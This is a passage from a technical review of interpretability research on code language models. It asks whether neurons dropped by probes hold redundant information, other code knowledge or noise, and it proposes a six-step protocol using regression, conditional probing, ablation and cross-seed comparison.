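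The three token-labelling probes of CodeGPT-Java mentioned earlier all used the same 9,984 neurons, but their scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points. RoBERTa's and GraphCodeBERT's scores varied less. A second run scored 0.9 points higher than the first for RoBERTa and 0.3 points higher for GraphCodeBERT.

Some of the gains may come from choosing among several attempts. The probe on all neurons gets one attempt, while clustering tries a range of thresholds and keeps one that does well. If nine attempts differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 3 points above the average. Most of the gains from clustering on token labelling are smaller than that. The exception is BERT's gain of 9.2 points, which is too large to explain this way, as is UniXcoder's gain of 10.5 points from layer selection.

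In the 2023 version, GraphCodeBERT's score rises from 89.3% to 98.2% with no neurons removed, which is an even clearer reason not to treat a higher score as proof of noise. Whatever caused that rise may also have raised CodeGPT's score in the same set of clustering runs, where its increase from 83.6% to 98.8% with 644 neurons would otherwise look like strong evidence of noise. The baseline also matters for GraphCodeBERT's smallest kept set, whose 49 neurons score 89.6%, slightly above the first baseline but almost nine points below the second.

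UniXcoder's result on Java is harder to dismiss because a separate selection of 599 neurons from the embedding layer scores 92.8%. In both runs, the probe does much better without the upper layers. Token labelling needs little of the context that those layers add, so their activity seems to interfere with the probe, which didn't learn to ignore it. A task about variables or control flow could need that same activity.

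### Improving a running model by removing parts

A gain after deletion is more informative when nobody trains a new probe. The later layers of a running model have fixed weights and can't learn to ignore a harmful signal, so an improvement shows that the deleted part interfered.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found large improvements of this kind. (Pratyusha Sharma of MIT is the first author here, not Arushi Sharma of the Iowa group.) Their method, LASER, works on the weight matrices inside a language model. It writes a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

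$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each component maps one pattern $v_i$ in the input to one pattern $u_i$ in the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. LASER keeps the strongest components and discards the rest. This slightly changes the activity of many neurons without removing any, which is consistent with the idea that noise may be only part of what a neuron holds.

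The researchers chose the layer and the number of components using a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered 13.1% of the factual questions in the CounterFact dataset correctly before the change and 24.0% after it. It improved mostly on facts that seldom occur in its training data. Results on other tests varied. GPT-J's accuracy at telling a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions, barely changed, from 19.6% to 19.5%. Cutting components from the feed-forward blocks helped in later layers but did harm in early ones.

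Sharma, Ash and Misra tested what the weak components contained by running the model with only those components in the matrix. On questions where LASER had corrected the model's answer, the model gave either very common words such as "the" or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. The researchers call these components noisy and suggest that the answers they produce conflict with the correct one.

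But a common word is often the right prediction in ordinary text. After LASER, GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix. So the discarded components helped slightly with general prediction, even though they interfered with factual questions. Some of that help may have been memorisation, because the researchers measured perplexity on the model's training data.

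Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, but they sometimes repeat an answer from the examples instead of working out a new one. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) also looked for individual neurons that cause this error. They asked models to count the vowels in words and collected the prompts on which the model wrongly repeated a number from an example. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up the neuron's estimated effect on the gap between the probabilities of the copied answers and the right one.

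Ali and colleagues then removed between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on further vowel-counting examples. They report that this improved results on a wide range of other tasks, such as forming plurals and naming a country's capital. They hadn't used those tasks to choose the neurons, so the gains can't come from selecting neurons whose removal happened to help on them.

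These neurons probably aren't useless either. A neuron that favours copying could help a model write code, which requires repeating variable names exactly. LASER and the copying experiment are good evidence that activity in a language model can harm a particular task, but weak evidence that the activity has no use.

### Neurons without a counterpart in another training run

If two models train on the same data from different random starting weights, useful features might appear in both, while accidental activity should differ. Rabin and colleagues cite an experiment by Morcos and colleagues that found this pattern in whole networks. Networks that generalised from the same data developed similar representations, and networks that memorised did not. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* compares single neurons in the same way.

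A neuron with no close match in a second model may hold noise, but the lack of a match is weak evidence on its own. Suppose one model stores $s$ and $u$ in two separate neurons, while another stores them as $(s+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-u)/\sqrt{2}$. Every correlation between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other is then 0.71 in size, so no neuron has an exact counterpart, even though both models hold the same information and no noise.

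### Why noise is harder to prove than usefulness

Writing Go showed that 315 units removed from Llama-3.1-8B were useful, but no single task can show that a neuron is useless.

The claim that a neuron helps on no task only makes sense for a list of tasks chosen beforehand. For any neuron whose activation varies, a researcher could define the task of predicting whether that activation is above its average, and the activation alone would be enough to do this perfectly.

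Suppose a researcher draws 20 tasks at random from such a list and the removed activity helps on none of them. The researcher can then be 95% confident that it helps on fewer than 14% of the listed tasks, because if it helped on 14%, the chance of drawing none of those tasks would be $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. The true share could be higher, because researchers usually choose tasks for which they have labelled data, and these tend to be simple classification tasks.

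Each negative result also depends on how sensitive the test is. With 2,040 test tokens and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the test could easily miss an improvement of half a point. The result also depends on whether the probe can use the information, and a linear probe can't use what P holds about $u$.

These limits apply to unrelated activity, but researchers can demonstrate the other kinds of noise directly. They can plant wrong labels in the training data and check whether removing a neuron erases the model's memory of them, as Maini and colleagues did. They can show interference by finding a deletion that improves one task and worsens another. They can detect overfitting by training the probe on more examples, which should shrink the gain from removing neurons if overfitting caused it.

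## Which experiment would separate the three explanations?

Regression can measure how much of a removed neuron is repeated information, probes can test the rest for other knowledge of code, and ablation can test whether the model uses either when it runs. The protocol below applies all three methods to the same model and the same kept sets, so that the results are about the same neurons.

One suitable model is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Its weights are free to download, it handles many programming languages, and Siam and colleagues ran a version of it in 2.9 GB of graphics memory.

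### Step 1: Choose a task and a kept set

The experiment needs a task on which the oracle scores much better than always guessing the most common label. Otherwise, matching the oracle proves little, as with code search. The task should also require context, unlike token labelling. One candidate is predicting a variable's declared type at a later use of that variable. In Java, the declaration usually comes earlier in the file, so a model that reads from left to right has already processed it, and a compiler can supply the labels.

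The oracle should also beat a probe on the embedding layer, where the only information available is the variable's name. Training and test code should come from different projects. A control task that gives each name a random type would show how much the probe memorises.

The researchers would work on one layer at a time, as Nanda and colleagues did with image models, to avoid counting the same coordinate again in every layer. They would also tune the learning rate separately for each probe size, because a rate that suits small probes could put the oracle at a disadvantage.

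Researchers would then repeat the ranking with perhaps ten random seeds and different samples of code. Carrying several complete kept sets through the later steps is better than keeping only the neurons that appear in every run, because one of two near-copies may be kept in some runs and the other in the rest, so both would be dropped.

### Step 2: Predict the removed neurons from the kept set

The researchers record the layer's activations on about 100,000 tokens. For each removed neuron, they fit a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large squared weights) on the kept neurons and compute R² on code from other projects, which gives the share of repeated information. With 200 kept neurons, overfitting would lower R² by only about 0.002 if the tokens were independent, and by somewhat more in practice because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

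*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses ridge regression to reconstruct a whole layer from some of its neurons, and weights each neuron's R² by its variance. In the proposed experiment, the researchers should report R² for each neuron separately, so that high-variance neurons don't dominate the result.

The regression should take only the kept neurons as inputs. *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (2020) instead predicts each activation from all the others in its layer. Suppose that two removed neurons both equal the property $u$, and no kept neuron carries information about it. Each removed neuron predicts the other perfectly, so this method would count both as redundant, even though removing both loses $u$. Regression on the kept neurons gives both an R² of 0.

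A random set of the same size as the kept set is a useful comparison. If the random set predicts the other neurons equally well, the repetition is spread through the layer and depends little on which neurons the ranking chose. The researchers should also try a small neural network of a size fixed beforehand as the predictor, to detect products such as the artificial neuron P.

### Step 3: Probe the removed set for the same task

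Next, the researchers train a new probe for variable types on the removed neurons alone. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* describes a related test that zeroes all of a trained probe's inputs except the top, bottom or randomly chosen neurons. The probe scored well with random neurons on some tasks, such as predicting detailed grammatical categories, and the paper concludes that the network spreads information about complex tasks across more neurons.

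The removed set is much larger than the kept set, which gives it an advantage. The researchers should also test random subsets of the removed set that are the same size as the kept set.

A high score would show that the removed neurons hold information useful for the task, but not that they repeat information in the kept ones. In the file-closing example, neurons N and F usually agree, but F holds knowledge that N lacks.

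### Step 4: Probe the remainder for other properties

The remainder $e(x)$ is what step 2 fails to predict. To find out whether it holds other knowledge of code, the researchers can adapt a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the kept activations $k$ together with the remainder, and another on the kept activations with zeros in place of the remainder:

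$$\text{gain} = \text{score}\big([k;\,e]\big) - \text{score}\big([k;\,0]\big)$$

Comparing separate probes on the removed and kept neurons could hide this gain. If the probe on the kept neurons identifies the types of common variables and the probe on the removed neurons identifies only those of rare ones, the removed neurons would score worse even though they contain information the kept ones lack.

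Hewitt and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in ELMo. They measured how much information about parts of speech a later layer adds to what is in the embedding layer. For the second layer above the embeddings, subtracting the embedding layer's score from the later layer's score gave 0.16 bits, while conditional probing gave 0.20 bits.

The researchers should choose which properties to test in advance. Syntax-tree depth and data-flow edges are sensible choices because Sharma and colleagues cite probing studies in which code models captured both to some extent. The researchers should also test the original task on unfamiliar projects, in other languages and with renamed variables. The choice of layer matters too. Yin and colleagues found that the middle layers of their models held the least detail about syntax, so failing to find syntax there would be little evidence that the lower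 layers lack it.

Three controls would make a gain easier to interpret:

- *Shuffled remainders* come from randomly chosen other tokens. They add as many inputs as the real remainder but no information about the token, so they show how much the extra inputs alone affect the score.
- *Control tasks* show whether the remainder merely helps the probe to memorise words.
- *Extra neurons that hold the same property as the kept set* show whether a gain comes from averaging out noise, as with the neurons B and B′.

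Correlated properties can also mislead a probe. For example, syntax-tree depth usually rises with indentation, so a probe might succeed by using indentation alone. Adding indentation and position in the file to both probes' inputs would remove most of this advantage. Java and C# are a poor pair for the tests on other languages, because Kargaran and colleagues could not clearly separate Java neurons from C# neurons in Llama 3.1. A gain on C# after ranking on Java might come from syntax that the two languages share.

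With **nonlinear dependence** between neurons, the result depends on how flexible the predictor and probes are. Suppose the kept neurons A and C hold $s$ and $u$, and the removed neuron P is their product. A small network that can multiply predicts P perfectly, so P counts as repeated information. If the predictor and probes are linear, the predictor cannot predict P, but P helps a probe predict $s \times u$, so it counts as other knowledge. If the predictor is linear and the probes are nonlinear, P is still unpredictable but looks like noise, because the probes can multiply A and C without it. The predictor and probes therefore need to be able to compute the same kinds of function.

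### Step 5: Ablate the removed neurons in the running model

Deleting all the neurons classed as task-irrelevant at once would probably break the model, whatever they contain. A better experiment would be to delete groups of them of increasing size and compare the effect of each with that of deleting a random group of the same size from the same layer.

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss its contribution, partly because of self-repair. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of six feed-forward units on 100 prompts. Without the strongest unit, two of the others were enough to keep the model's predictions close to the original. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was about 0.2.

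Next-token loss is a better measure here than the number of working programs. It is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. When Siam and colleagues deleted about 35% of the 1.5B code model's feed-forward units, 92% of its outputs ended in repetitive loops or failed to stop properly. After fine-tuning, 1.5% did. A model that can't stop can fail a programming test even if it still knows a good deal about code. Next-token loss avoids this problem because the model predicts existing code instead of continuing from its own output.

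The test code should include several languages and many projects, and the researchers should report the loss for each separately, since an average can hide damage.

#### Zero, the mean or a predicted value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information that the component provided, while "spoofing" inserts false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that harms the model least.

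The test covered attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-small, on a task where the model chooses the name that completes a sentence. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the importance these components appeared to have when replaced with zero or the mean therefore came from the replacement value.

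Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found smaller differences between constants when they ablated many neurons at once. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in OPT-1.3B, whose next-token loss was 2.24 before ablation:

| Replacement value | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| the neuron's most common value | 2.93 |
| the neuron's mean | 3.09 |
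| zero | 3.19 |
| its value on random or generated text | 4.26 to 4.89 |

The gap between the mean and zero is within the variation between runs. The last row shows that a realistic value can do more harm than a constant if it comes from the wrong input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating neurons chosen for language tasks with mean values lowered accuracy on those tasks by 6.2 points. Using values from an alternative input instead pushed the model towards the wrong answer and lowered accuracy by 19.6 points.

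The choice between zero and the mean matters more in some models than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much each value reduced accuracy on grammatical tests. The correlation between the two reductions was at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. This matters for the CodeGPT models, which are based on GPT-2. Zero sometimes gives more stable results than the mean, as *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports for reward models, which score a language model's answers.

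The researchers should therefore use both values, and trust a drop in performance more if it appears with both. But replacing a neuron's activation with any constant removes both the repeated part and the remainder. To remove only the remainder, $e(x)$, they could also replace each removed activation with its prediction from the kept set, $f(k(x))$, as the model runs. If performance hardly changes, the model doesn't need the remainder for this code, although it may still depend on the repeated part.

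The predicted activations vary less than the real ones, and this alone could disturb later layers. Adding a remainder from another token would restore the usual variation, but it might also add wrong information. If the loss rises on the same kind of code with and without this added remainder, the original remainder probably holds something useful for that code.

### Step 6: Compare models trained from other seeds

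Comparing models from different training runs provides weaker evidence about whether the remainder is accidental. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for feed-forward units with close counterparts in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each unit, they found the highest correlation with any unit in each of the other models and subtracted a baseline computed from randomly rotated layers. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT-2-medium (about 1.3%) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2-small.

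This doesn't mean that 96% to 99% of the units are noise, because two models can mix the same information differently. The share of matching units also depends on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, it is 11.3% late in training with a threshold of 0.4, but 2.4% with 0.6.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the activations of units without a counterpart usually follow a bell curve. Random noise and sums of many small, independent features both often have this shape, so it doesn't show whether a unit is useful.

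Regression would be a fairer test than matching single neurons. The researchers would predict the remainder from a whole layer of a model trained from another seed, and measure R² on code not used to fit the regression. They would also need to repeat this with an untrained model of the same design, because its activations depend on the text too and might predict part of the remainder without any learned knowledge. Only an improvement over this baseline would suggest that both trained models had learned the same thing, though what they learned might still have no use.

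A small group can't retrain Qwen2.5-Coder several times, but it could run this step on the GPT-2 models, whose weights are public, or train a few small models on code. Either way, the result might not hold for Qwen.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it applied to nearly all of the removed activity, but real neurons probably fall between the columns.

| Test | Repeated information | Other code knowledge | Noise | What the test cannot separate |
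|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the ranking | near-copies swap places | kept set fairly stable | kept set fairly stable | other knowledge from noise |
| 2. Predict removed neurons from the kept set | high R² | low R² | low R² | other knowledge from noise |
| 3. Probe the removed set for the same task | score near the kept set's | anything from guessing to the kept set's score | guessing | other knowledge from repetition (high score) or from noise (low score) |
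| 4. Add the remainder to a probe | little or no gain | gain on at least one listed task | no gain | repeated information from noise |
| 5a. Replace neurons with a constant | loss may rise | loss rises on some code | loss rises only because of the replacement value | repeated information from other knowledge |
| 5b. Replace neurons with their predictions | little change | loss rises on some code | little change | repeated information from noise |
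| 6. Predict the remainder from another seed | little remainder to predict | better than an untrained model | no better than an untrained model | useful features from useless ones that both models learn |

Steps 2 and 4 together can separate all three explanations, because step 2 measures the repetition and step 4 tests what is left. No single row can do this. Test 5b then shows whether the running model uses what is left. A group with little time could run steps 1, 2 and 4 on stored activations without changing the model.

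### An invented neuron

Suppose these steps give the following results for one removed neuron, Q. The neuron and its numbers are invented.

- The kept set predicts 60% of Q's variance on new code, which leaves a remainder of 40%.
- Syntax-tree depth, data flow and types predict 37.5% of the remainder, or 15% of Q's variance. The kept set doesn't contain this information.
- The other 25% remains unexplained.

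Apart from sampling error, the 25% is an upper limit on the noise in Q. A researcher using a small neural network might find that 6 of the 25 percentage points come from a product of two kept neurons, which would make them repeated information. Another 4 might depend on whether the code belongs to a test file, a property that wasn't on the original list. The limit would then fall to 15%. Further work could lower it again, but couldn't prove that the rest is noise.

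These percentages also don't show how useful each part is. Suppose 2 of the 15 points tied to other properties indicate whether a variable can be null (hold no value). If Q's variance is 1, this signal is either +0.14 or −0.14, and the rest of the remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.62. If that rest follows a bell curve, a probe that subtracts the predictable 60% and uses only Q's remainder would be right about whether the variable can be null about 59% of the time.

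If 100 removed neurons each hold this same weak signal, and the rest of each remainder is independent of the others, a probe that averages the remainders would be right about 99% of the time. Testing each remainder separately could miss this. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) similarly concludes that measuring the information in individual neurons isn't enough to understand a network.

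The repeated 60% might be unnecessary for a new probe but important to the model, if later layers take the information from Q instead of from the kept neurons. Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, make the same distinction between how much a neuron affects the loss and whether other neurons can reconstruct it. A neuron can have a large effect even if another is identical to it, or almost none despite being unique. How selectively a neuron responds to one class of image also does not correlate strongly with the effect of ablating it, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018).

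### Neurons or learned directions

The protocol assumes that single neurons are sensible units to keep or remove. In the earlier example, a layer stores $s$ and $u$ in two neurons as $(s+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-u)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe needs both neurons to predict $s$ perfectly, so the researchers would remove neither. If they instead described the layer by the directions $s$ and $u$, they would keep $s$ and remove $u$, which is entirely other knowledge. The share removed would rise from 0% to 50%, even though the layer contains the same information.

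A sparse autoencoder can find such directions. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large collection. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a property that people can recognise. The researchers could run the protocol on features instead of neurons, which might split a mixed neuron such as M into two features. Features may also suit step 6 better, because Lan and colleagues, whose work is cited in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found significant alignment between the features of different language models.

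But an autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly, and the part it misses could contain knowledge as well as noise. The researchers would have to test that part too. The autoencoder's features also depend on its size and training, so a different autoencoder might divide the same activity differently.

Whether to test coordinates or autoencoder features depends on the purpose. Storing or deleting coordinates requires results for coordinates, since a feature usually involves many of them. Features would probably be more useful for learning what the model has learned about code. Running steps 2 and 4 on both would show how much the answer depends on this choice.

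### Studies that combine several steps

The deletion experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Siam and colleagues came closest to combining steps 4 and 5 on code models. Yin and colleagues also trained probes for syntax, but on whole layers rather than on the activity that the kept units fail to predict. Neither group tested how well the kept units predict the deleted ones.

Siam and colleagues would need new recordings to separate the three explanations. They stored one average activation per unit for each of 2,400 prompts, which is too few for a regression on the more than 5,000 units that remain in each layer of the 1.5B model. Recording activations for every token would provide enough data.

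Santacroce and colleagues combined parts of steps 2 and 5 when they pruned feed-forward units from GPT-type models during fine-tuning. They estimated each surviving unit's effect on the loss and its similarity to other units, and found that the best pruning methods balanced the two. However, they compared units only in pairs, which misses information that a unit shares with a combination of others. Taking the same measurements on the units about to be deleted, instead of the survivors, would be closer to the protocol.

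*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* combines steps 5 and 6. Zeroing the roughly 5% of units with counterparts in other training runs changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing units without counterparts changed them very little. This suggests that recurring units tend to matter more. But the paper describes the units without counterparts as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the feed-forward units. It would be surprising if a model could lose so many with so little effect, so the researchers may have zeroed a smaller sample. Repeating the test with groups of equal size would settle whether recurring units matter more.
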